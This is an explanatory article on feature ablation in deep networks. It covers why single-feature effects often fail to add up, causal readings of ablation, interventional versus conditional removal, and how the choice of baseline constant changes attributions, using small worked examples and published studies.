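# Fixing Input Features to Constants in Deep Networks, and When Their Separate Effects Add Up

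## What is measured when an input feature is fixed to a constant?

Feature ablation measures how much a trained neural network's output depends on one part of its input. A researcher runs the network on the complete input, replaces one part with a fixed value, runs the network again and records the difference between the two outputs. The part can be a column in a table of patient records, a patch of a photograph, a word, or a whole document in a prompt. The researcher can do this without access to the network's weights.

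The result is one number per feature. These numbers can be read as shares of the output only if they add up, meaning that replacing several features at once changes the output by the sum of their separate changes. In deep networks, the numbers often don't add up, and two networks with two inputs each are enough to show how the sum can be too large or too small.

### Single-feature and joint effects

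Write f for the network. It takes an input x made up of d features and returns one number. Most networks return many numbers, for instance a probability for each of a thousand classes, and f is then the one under study. A feature is whatever part of the input the researcher decides to change as one unit. Each feature i has a baseline b_i, the constant that takes the place of its actual value. The single-feature effect of feature i is

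Δ_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline).

It is positive when the actual value gives a higher output than the baseline does, and negative when it gives a lower one. For a set S of features that the researcher replaces all at once, the joint effect is

Δ_S = f(x) − f(x with all features in S set to their baselines).

The effects are additive if the joint effect equals the sum of the single-feature effects for every set S under study. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same two differences with zero as the constant and call the one-feature version Occlusion-1.

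Δ_i compares a feature's actual value with the constant used as its baseline, so a different constant can give a different effect. Δ_i also depends on the input's other features, so the same feature with the same value can have a large effect in one sentence or photograph and none in another.

### Two networks with two inputs

Many deep networks build their outputs from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which let positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take the input x = (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), and consider two functions:

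Network A: f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B: f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

With two features that are each either at their actual value or at baseline, there are four settings to run.

| Setting (x1, x2) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), nothing replaced | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), feature 1 at baseline | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), feature 2 at baseline | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0), both at baseline | 0 | 0 |

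Network A outputs 0 unless its two inputs sum to more than 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers the sum to exactly 1, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and each single-feature effect is 1. Setting both inputs to 0 also lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the joint effect is 1, while the single effects sum to 2.

Network B outputs its maximum value, 1, when at least one input is on. If both are on, setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each single-feature effect is 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a joint effect of 1. A researcher who ran only the single replacements would conclude that neither input matters.

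An ordinary network can compute the min in network B with one ReLU: min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). If the inputs sum to less than 1, the ReLU outputs 1 − x1 − x2, and subtracting that from 1 leaves x1 + x2. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show that methods that perturb one input at a time can underrate features once their contribution has saturated. Gradients also underrate both inputs at (1, 1), where they are zero because a tiny change in either input doesn't change the output.

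The difference Δ_12 − Δ_1 − Δ_2 is the interaction residual of the pair. It is −1 for network A, where the output requires both features, and +1 for network B, where either feature is enough. When the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, network A computes a logical AND and network B computes a logical OR.

Ancona and colleagues found something like network B in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They set the pixels of a digit to zero one after another, following either the ranking from Occlusion-1 or the ranking from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. The Occlusion-1 ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the central area matters much while its neighbours are present, but that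 the output drops once several of them are set to zero. This is one image and one network, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### Removing one feature or restoring one

Δ_i starts from the full input and takes one feature away. A researcher could just as well start from the all-baseline input and put one feature back:

R_i = f(baseline with feature i at its actual value) − f(baseline).

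On networks A and B the two designs give opposite results.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one: Δ_1, Δ_2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Restore one: R_1, R_2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Joint effect Δ_12 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction residual | −1 | +1 |

Restoring one input of network A raises the sum only to the threshold, so the output is still zero, while restoring one input of network B raises the output to its maximum. Both columns of single-input numbers are correct, but they describe changes from different starting points.

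Suppose two features are removed one at a time, feature 1 first, taking the full input to the baseline. Removing feature 1 changes the output by Δ_1, and removing feature 2 then changes it by R_2, because this step reverses the restoration of feature 2. The total change is therefore Δ_12 = Δ_1 + R_2 in every network. Subtracting both single-feature effects, Δ_1 and Δ_2, leaves an interaction residual of R_2 − Δ_2, which also equals R_1 − Δ_1, as removing the features in the opposite order shows. So if a feature's remove-one and restore-one effects differ, the pair is not additive, and the difference R_i − Δ_i is the amount by which Δ_12 exceeds Δ_1 + Δ_2.

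This check is weaker with more features. Suppose a network has three inputs, all equal to 1, with baseline 0, and outputs 1 when at least two inputs are on and 0 otherwise, as min(1, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1)) does. Removing any one input leaves two on, so the output stays at 1. Starting from the baseline, restoring any one input leaves only one on, so the output stays at 0. Every remove-one and restore-one effect is therefore zero, although the joint effect of all three inputs is 1. The two designs measure only changes next to the full input and next to the baseline, whereas this network's output changes between one and two inputs on.

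Interpretability researchers have described the same asymmetry in activation patching, which replaces a network's internal activity during a run on one input with activity recorded on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through an AND circuit and an OR circuit. Patching corrupted activity into a clean run, which corresponds to removing an input feature, detects both inputs of the AND and neither input of the OR. Patching clean activity into a corrupted run, which corresponds to restoring a feature, does the reverse. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), removal identifies what is necessary for the output, and restoration identifies what is sufficient to recover it. Relative to the chosen baseline, each input of network A is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and each input of network B is sufficient but not necessary.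 *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score answers by human preference, offers the two directions as separate modes, with replacement by zeros as a third.

For input features, removing one is much the more usual design, and "single-feature effect" without further comment means Δ_i.

### Replacement and deletion

Both designs replace a feature with a constant. Deletion instead removes the feature, which shortens the input. This cannot be done with a network that takes only inputs of a fixed size, such as a table row of twelve numbers or an image of set dimensions. But language models accept inputs of many lengths, so a researcher can delete a word from a text.

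Deleting a word from a prompt also moves every later word to an earlier position, gives the words on either side new neighbours, and shortens the text. Replacing the word leaves the surrounding words in place, but the replacement adds content of its own. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", followed by the start of a sentence about his personal interests, and replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". The measured effect of the city is then the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle, not the effect of naming a city at all. Deleting the city could give a different number.

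The distinction between replacing a feature and deleting it is not always clear in practice. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so replacing a one-word city name with a two-word name may change the length of the network's input. Miglani and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the features are four worked examples placed before a film review in a prompt, and the baseline is the prompt without any examples. Their software handles this like any other ablation, but it is deletion in the sense used here.

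### From grey squares to a common framework

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made the method familiar in computer vision with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and wanted to know whether it located the object in a picture or relied on the surrounding scene. They moved a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

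A second quantity recorded for the same squares was the total activity in one feature map, a grid of internal units that all respond to the same kind of pattern. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Both measurements used the same replacement, so the difference in which part of the picture mattered came from the choice of f.

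The size of the occluding square also affects the result. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey patches of several sizes, and the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. We would expect this if neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, as the two inputs of network B do, because the pixels around a small patch would still carry most of what it hides. Covering a large patch is the same as ablating many small ones jointly, so whether its effect counts as "single" or "joint" depends only on where the researcher draws the boundaries of a feature.

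Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied erasure to language processing at several levels in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Their networks received each word as a vector, a list of 50 numbers. They erased single positions by replacement, setting them to 0, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer. With GloVe, a popular set of vectors, position 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed that position from the data and retrained the network, position 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not fall.

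In that last result, ablating position 31 had a large effect on the trained network, yet a network trained without it did the task equally well. The single-feature effect measures how ablation changes the output of one trained network with its weights fixed. Only retraining without the feature can show whether the task can be solved without it.

Li and colleagues also erased words, in networks that judged the sentiment of film reviews. Their highest-ranked words included "masterpiece" and "dreadful", as one would hope. Some scores were negative, which in their reading means that the network did better without the word. One such word was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", with a score of −0.82. (The formula in the paper, taken literally, yields the opposite sign, so anyone reusing it should check the direction on a clear case first.)

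They also looked for the smallest set of words in a hotel review whose removal would flip the network's decision about, for example, the service or the rooms. Because this is a search over joint effects, it can succeed on a text that behaves like network B, where removing any single word would change nothing. The search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sets doubles with every additional word, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove and accepted an approximate answer.

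*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places 26 related methods in one scheme that defines each method by three choices.

Methods that explain a network by removing features make three choices. The first is how to remove the features. A method can set them to zero or another constant, blur part of an image, fill the gap with samples from a generative model, average over many plausible values, or train a separate network for each set of features. The second is which behaviour to explain, which can be the output for one input, the error on one input, or the error over a whole dataset. The third is how to summarise the influence of each feature. A method can remove features one at a time, include them one at a time, average over many combinations, or pick out a small set of features that matter most.

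In this grid, the effect Δ_i uses a constant for removal, the output on one input as the behaviour, and removal of one feature at a time as the summary. Occlusion as in Zeiler and Fergus uses the same combination. Permutation tests, which shuffle a feature's values across a dataset, also use the remove-one summary but differ in removal and behaviour. Only one method in the scheme uses the restore-one summary, and it trains a separate network on each feature alone.

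Covert and colleagues require that once a feature is removed, the output no longer depends on its value. This favours constants, which always meet the requirement because they replace every actual value with the same b_i. Blurring does not meet it, because a mountain remains recognisable after a blur and the output may still vary with it. The requirement does not address whether the network responds sensibly to the constant.

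*Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects feature removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which means finding the cause of an outcome by comparing two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. A remove-one ablation compares the full input and the altered input in this way.

The term "feature ablation" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, it means retraining the model without the feature. Elsewhere, and in the software that most people are likely to use, it means replacing the feature in an already trained network. The GloVe result shows how much the two can differ.

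### What the software computes

Captum is an open-source library from Meta for explaining networks written in PyTorch. Its *Feature Ablation* routine implements the remove-one definition by running the network on the unchanged input, then on altered copies, and subtracting. The baseline is zero unless the user specifies another. Applied to the two small networks at (1, 1), the routine would return 1 for each feature in network A and 0 for each feature in network B.

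By default, Captum's routine treats each number in the input as a separate feature. The user can supply a mask that groups numbers together. The routine then replaces all the numbers in a group at once and assigns the group's joint effect to each member as its score. If both inputs of network B were in one group, Captum would report 1 for each, and adding these scores would count the joint effect twice. In the documentation's example, a 4 by 4 grid of values is divided into 2 by 2 blocks, so each block's effect appears four times.

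Another setting, which only affects speed, lets the routine process several ablations in a single call to the network. The call contains several copies of the input, each with a different feature at baseline, so the results are still remove-one effects, not the effect of a joint replacement.

Miglani and colleagues recommend grouping features that go together, such as a city and its state, and acknowledge that ablating features individually may miss interactions between them. Individual ablation takes d + 1 runs of the network for d features, while testing every combination takes 2^d. With 16 features, that is 17 runs compared with 65,536, and testing every pair would add 120 runs to the 17. None of the 17 runs sets two features to baseline at once, so their scores can't be used to tell whether the effects add up.

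## In what sense is the measured change a causal effect?

Replacing a feature with a constant and rerunning the network is an experiment, and the resulting change in output is a causal effect of the feature on the network's output, in the strict statistical sense. The same feature may have a very different effect, or none, in the world the data describe.

### Setting a value and observing a value

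Judea Pearl's theory of causality distinguishes observing that a variable has a value from setting it to that value. He writes setting X to x as do(X = x). In his models, each variable is a function of its direct causes, and do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard example of ice cream sales and drownings. Both rise in hot weather, so days with high sales have more drownings, but increasing sales on a cold day would not cause any drownings.

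Outside a computer, the effect of an intervention is hard to learn from records, because other causes vary together with the one under study, as the weather does here. Statisticians call this confounding. Nor can anyone observe the same day with both high and low sales. Neither problem arises with a network. The experimenter sets every input, so no outside cause can move two of them together, and can run the same function on the same input twice, changing one value in between. The single-feature effect is therefore

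Δ_i = f(x) − f(x after do(x_i = b_i)),

and two runs give it exactly. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the whole network as one of Pearl's models and define an individual causal effect as the output after the intervention minus the output before it. This is Δ_i with the sign reversed.

The measured change is the effect of one input on the output while the other inputs keep their present values. The effect passes through the network's internal components, which respond to the new value as they would to any other. If the network samples its output at random, as language models usually do when writing text, f has to be a probability or an average over many runs.

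### Claims about the network and claims about the world

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an intervention on the network changes only the numbers. For example, setting the blood pressure column in a patient's row to 120 shows what the network would output for that row, but it doesn't change the patient's blood pressure or risk. For the effect on the output, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, not how the true features influence one another.

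A network can depend on an input that has no effect on the outcome in the world. If it predicts drownings from ice cream sales alone, changing the sales figure changes the prediction, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. A network can also ignore an input that does affect the outcome. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on artificial sequences in which only the first three values determined the class. It reached 98.94% accuracy, yet their method gave the third value no effect. To check, they replaced each of the three values in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times for the first value, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The method was therefore right that the third value had no effect on the network's prediction, even though it helped determine the true class.

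Cheng and colleagues work out when an effect in the model does indicate a direct cause in the world. They consider the average effect of switching a binary feature from 0 to 1, and prove that it is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

- the independences in the data match those in the true causal graph
- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the inputs precisely
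- there are no unobserved variables
- no input is a consequence of the outcome

For instance, the last condition excludes a model that infers an infection from a fever, since bringing down the fever would not cure the infection. The result is weaker when some causes are unobserved. Inputs that stand in for a hidden cause then also get non-zero effects, and some inputs that are neither causes nor stand-ins may get them too. If a hidden cause has no observed parent or child, the measured effects cannot be interpreted as causal.

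The model intervention effect is causal for the network's output, which is the outcome Janzing and colleagues have in mind when they call it causal. Cheng and colleagues call it "inherently association" because they are talking about the real outcome, for which the effect is only as good as the associations the network learned from.

### An unused input that gets credit

In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal, both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half. The network computes f(x1, x2) = x1. At the input (1, 1), setting input 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while setting input 2 to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the effect of input 2 is zero.

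Instead of setting a feature to one constant, a researcher can remove it by averaging the output over many of its values. Interventional (or "marginal") removal draws these values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining features' values. Conditional (or "observational") removal draws them only from data that share the remaining features' values. Replacing a feature with a constant is a form of interventional removal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the limiting case with a single reference value.

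| Features left in place | Interventional removal of the rest | Conditional removal of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to input 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Credit to input 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The entries differ when only input 2 remains. Conditional removal then averages only over data in which input 2 is 1, and in those data input 1 is always 1 too. The credit in the last two rows is the Shapley value, which for two features is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Under conditional removal, input 2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets a credit of 1/4 even though the output never depends on it.

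Conditional removal also stops the effects from adding up, even though this network just copies one input and its effects add up exactly for every choice of constants. Removing either input alone changes nothing, because its value can still be inferred from the other, while removing both lowers the average output from 1 to 1/2. The interaction residual is therefore +1/2, the same sign as for a network in which either input is enough. This residual comes entirely from the correlation in the data, so conditional removal can't show whether a network combines its inputs additively.

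The correlation need not be perfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works through a linear model β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Under conditional removal, input 1 gets

β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2).

If the model ignores input 1, so that β1 = 0, this still leaves ρβ2x1/2.

### The dispute over removal

Janzing and colleagues reject conditioning because it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. They focused on SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Its original theory specified conditional averages, which its code approximated with interventional ones. They argued that the interventional averages were the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake. In their experiments on linear models, interventional removal came closer to the true contribution of each input. This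 adds little to the argument, because they define the true contribution as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is what interventional removal gives for a linear model.

One argument for conditional removal is that it avoids off-distribution inputs. Interventional removal can combine an age below 16 with a driving licence, to take Rozenfeld's example, and the output then depends on how the network extrapolates to people who don't exist. Conditional removal can also detect dependence on information the network wasn't given directly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditioning because it correlates with the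 inputs. If the omitted variable were a protected characteristic, an auditor might well want to know this.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an application for each side. The first is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the other ranking did. This result was almost guaranteed, because resetting inputs is an intervention and the model is linear on the log-odds scale. But an applicant who wants a different decision does need to know which changes lower the prediction fastest.

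Their other application is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditioning spread credit back over the group and recovered more of the 40. But when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs during training, interventional values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. So even here, the advantage of conditioning came from compensating for Lasso's tendency to drop correlated genes.

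Rozenfeld objects that conditioning treats correlation as causation. Fixing input 1 and adjusting input 2 to match treats input 1 as a cause of input 2, and fixing input 2 instead treats input 2 as the cause. The Shapley value averages over both cases, although neither input need cause the other. He regards impossible inputs as a practical problem, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation, and the invented causal links as an error of principle.

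Conditioning doesn't reliably identify causes in the world either. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), carbohydrate intake alone carries no information about the predicted outcome, but it becomes correlated with the outcome once the person's glucose level is known, so it appears important. Avoiding this requires causal knowledge from outside the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses such knowledge about the features, so a feature can get credit for its indirect effect through another feature as well as its direct effect.

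Recent work tends to favour interventional removal, but conditional removal is still in use. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) removes features interventionally by default and examines conditional removal separately. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each removed feature independently, ignoring even the correlations among the removed features. Intervention seems to us the right choice for studying what a network does with its inputs, and the age and licence example is then a reason to choose the replacement values carefully.

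### Averaging the effect over other inputs

Δ_i describes one input. To describe a feature in general, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of setting x_i to a value α as

ACE(α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline,

where y is the output and the expectation runs over the other inputs. Their baseline is an output, unlike the input constant b_i: they average E[y | do(x_i = α)] over all values of α in the feature's range, with equal weight. They also allow a chosen reference value in place of this average. With b_i as the reference, the average causal effect is the mean of Δ_i over the data for a feature whose actual value is α.

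The direct way to compute the expectation is to set x_i to α in every training example, run the network and average. Because this is slow for many values of α, they approximate it. They assume that the inputs don't cause one another, though a common cause may make them correlated. Setting x_i then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the training data supply its means and covariances. The approximation is

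E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C).

Here μ is the vector of input means with α in position i, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, and C is the covariance matrix with the entries for x_i set to zero. Finally, fitting a polynomial to the results gives the effect for any α.

The formula requires f to be smooth. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula reduces to f(μ), the output for the average input. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with x1 fixed at 0.4 and x2 equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outputs are 0 and 0.4, so their mean is 0.2, but the formula gives ReLU(0.4 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.

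Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step, and some feed each output back in as the next input. In these networks, changing an early input changes later ones, so the recorded means and covariances no longer apply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this by setting the early input to α in each training sequence, letting the network generate what follows, and estimating the means and covariances from the generated sequences. The resulting effect includes the early input's influence through later inputs. Holding the later inputs at their recorded values would correctly measure a different effect, which excludes that influence.

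They applied this to a network trained on flight data and examined a slippery-runway landing that the flight recorder report had marked as anomalous. Lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown was strongly affected by acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the report. This suggests that the network had learned something sensible about landings, but the trajectories were simulated by the network rather than measured in an experiment on an aircraft.

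### Does a baseline isolate the causal effect?

*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) states as a proposition that setting any group of features to a baseline b isolates their causal effect on the network. They argue in a three-sentence proof that the baseline does not depend on how the data arose and the experimenter controls it from outside, so any resulting variation in the output is due to the intervention.

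The measured change is a causal effect on the network's output, provided that the network's weights stay fixed, any randomness is switched off or averaged out, and nothing else in the input changes. The last condition can fail unnoticed. For example, if the software computes body mass index from a patient's weight and height before passing all three to the network, changing the weight in the patient's record also changes the body mass index, while changing it after that step changes only the weight.

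The proof uses no property of b except that it is an external constant, and so it holds equally for zero, the mean or an absurd value. It can't support the further suggestion by Diallo and colleagues that the baseline neutralises a feature. Nor does it give the effect of each feature within a group. In network B, where either input is enough, the two single-feature effects and the joint effect are all exact causal effects, yet they don't add up. (Diallo and colleagues also report an "average causal effect", but theirs is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and can't be compared with the quantity of the same name above.)

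Speaking of "the" causal effect of a feature is also misleading, because the effect is different for each setting of the other inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss the function *y* = *ab* with a baseline of 2 for both inputs. Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.5 to *a* at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). They call this misleading, since *a* has the same value and baseline both times. But with *b* held fixed, raising *a* from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The average effect over the two inputs is 52.5, which is wrong for both. If *b* were −1 and 1 equally often, the average effect would be zero, although changing *a* would change the output every time.

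The same dependence keeps the separate effects from adding up to the joint effect. At (3, 5), replacing a lowers the output by 5 and replacing b lowers it by 9, but replacing both lowers it by 11, from 15 to 4, rather than by 14. This is because once b is at its baseline of 2, replacing a lowers the output by only 2.

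## How does the choice of the constant change the result?

If a feature contributes wx to a network's output, replacing its value x with the constant b changes that contribution to wb. The single-feature effect is therefore

Δ = w(x − b).

With w = 3 and x = 2, the effect is 6 when the baseline b is 0 and −9 when b is 5. The sign changes only because x is above the first baseline and below the second.

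The baseline also affects which feature looks most important. Suppose a second feature of the same input has a weight of 1 and a value of 7.

| Baseline for both features | Effect of feature 1 (w = 3, x = 2) | Effect of feature 2 (w = 1, x = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | −9 | 2 |

With a baseline of 0, feature 2 has a slightly larger effect than feature 1. With a baseline of 2, feature 1 seems to have no effect. With a baseline of 5, feature 1 has by far the larger effect, in the opposite direction.

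In a non-linear network, changing the baseline from b to b′ changes Δ_i by the network's output with feature i set to b minus its output with feature i set to b′, keeping the other features unchanged. This difference does not depend on the feature's actual value. Two studies of the same network that use different baselines can therefore report different effects for the same feature and both be correct.

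### Features that already equal the baseline

Feature 1 has no effect at a baseline of 2 because its value is already 2. In any network, linear or not, setting a feature to the value it already has leaves the input and output unchanged. A black pixel therefore has a measured effect of zero under a black baseline, even if the network depends on that pixel being black.

The choice of constant matters most where darkness or absence is the evidence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet as an image. Disease can appear as a missing pressure wave, which means low values. A baseline of zero is close to those values, so it suppresses the effect in the region a doctor would point to. In a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can likewise show up as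 a missing boundary.

A white baseline has the same problem, because it hides white pixels. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, credit Ancona and colleagues with the general point that the baseline has to come from the range of possible inputs, so an ordinary value equal to it is indistinguishable from a placeholder. Before concluding from a zero effect that a feature is unimportant, a researcher should check whether x_i was equal to b_i and, if so, try another constant.

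### What each constant assumes about absence

Zero is the usual default, based on reasoning from linear models, where a zero input contributes nothing whatever its weight. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the choice is still quite arbitrary if the researcher replaces only part of an image, or if the network adds constant bias terms. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. If every column of a table has been rescaled to a mean of 0, zero is an average value. In the original units, zero can be unrealistic, as it would be for a living patient's blood pressure.

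Replacing a feature with its mean assumes that an average value carries no particular information. According to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the mean is the constant that minimizes the squared error in the output if the output is linear in the feature, with a slope and intercept that don't depend on the feature's value. In a non-linear network, the mean can be arbitrarily bad. It may also be a value that never occurs. For example, if 30% of patients smoke and the data records smokers as 1 and non-smokers as 0, the mean is 0.3.

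Blurring a patch of an image, which isn't strictly replacement by a constant, assumes that the evidence is in the fine detail.

For language models, the constant can also be a mask token. Some models are trained to predict the word behind this placeholder, so their training includes text in which it stands for something unknown. For models trained without it, the placeholder is just another unusual word.

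A domain reference is a constant chosen using knowledge of the subject. For a brain scan, it could be the pixel-by-pixel average of all healthy scans in the training data. The effect of a patch is then the change in output when average healthy tissue replaces it, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know than a comparison with a black patch. But "absent" now means "free of disease", which is narrower than "unknown". One patient's anatomy also won't line up exactly with the average, so the inserted patch may have visible edges.

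Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the network's decision boundary, where the network favours neither class, and they propose a search that finds such a point for each input. They tested it on synthetic data only. A boundary contains many points, so neutrality alone doesn't determine the baseline. For example, if a network's log-odds are x1 + x2 − 2 and the input is (3, 3), the baselines (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) are all neutral because they give log-odds of 0. But the effects of x1 and x2 are 2 and 2 with the first baseline, 1 and 3 with the second, and 3 and 1 with the third. Morasso and colleagues therefore need a further rule for choosing among boundary points.

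### Averaging over many baselines

A researcher who can't justify a single constant can average the effects over many. Expected Gradients does this for Integrated Gradients by drawing baselines at random from the training data. For ablation, the average effect is f(x) minus the mean output over the replacement values, which is the interventional removal discussed earlier.

In a linear network, averaging the effects over several baselines gives the same result as using the mean as the only baseline. The two results can differ in a non-linear network. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x − 2), the actual value is 3, and the baselines are 0 and 4. The output is 1 at the actual value and 0 and 2 at the baselines, so the effects are 1 and −1 and their average is 0. The mean baseline, 2, gives an output of 0 and an effect of 1.

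Averaging reduces the problem of features that equal their baseline, since a black pixel will differ from most of the values drawn for it. But effects of opposite sign can cancel, as they do here, and averaging over 50 baselines takes about 50 times as many runs. The inputs may also be unrealistic even though each training scan is realistic, because they place a patch of one patient's scan inside another's.

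Geiger and colleagues compared several baselines on three sets of medical images in which experts had marked the diseased region. Each number below is the share of the total attribution that fell outside the marked region. The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, so the numbers are not single-feature effects, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters when the network and the method stay the same.

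| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy version of the same scan | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

No standard baseline was best everywhere. Blurring did better than zeros on chest X-rays but much worse on brain scans. The last row shows the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, which uses a generative model (here, a diffusion model) to produce a version of the patient's scan without the disease. They require this baseline to be neutral for the network, plausible as a scan, and close to the original.

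The healthy version's lead in the table is less impressive than it looks. Pixels that equal their baseline get no attribution, however the network uses them, and a good healthy version is identical to the original outside the diseased region, so lower attribution there is almost guaranteed. For example, if a classifier had learned to recognise a hospital from a label in the corner of the image, the healthy version would keep the label, and the label would get no attribution. This baseline is useful for measuring how the diseased tissue affects the output, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether the network relies on something else.

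### Reactions to the replacement

Replacing a feature's value can change the output because the original information is lost or because the new value misleads the network. Li and Janson call the first effect "deletion" and the second "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different, ordinary one. The new value can also contradict the remaining features, which produces an off-distribution input that the network was never trained to handle.

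They illustrate the difference with a network that distinguishes two possible inputs, outputting the probabilities (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. If the information that separates them were removed, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the other input's value, the network gives the wrong answer with complete confidence and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is ordinary here, so spoofing doesn't require an off-distribution input.

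Jain and colleagues named the systematic distortion caused by replacement *missingness bias*. Their 2022 experiments used networks that are now old, but they remain the clearest demonstration. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and passed the images to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With half of each image gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. The predicted classes were already largely unrelated to the original ones when a quarter of an image was black. In one photograph of a flatworm, the network gave a wrong class whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection.

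For comparison, they used a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and handles each as a token with its own position. This let them delete the tokens of removed patches instead of replacing the patches with a constant. The transformer often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class.

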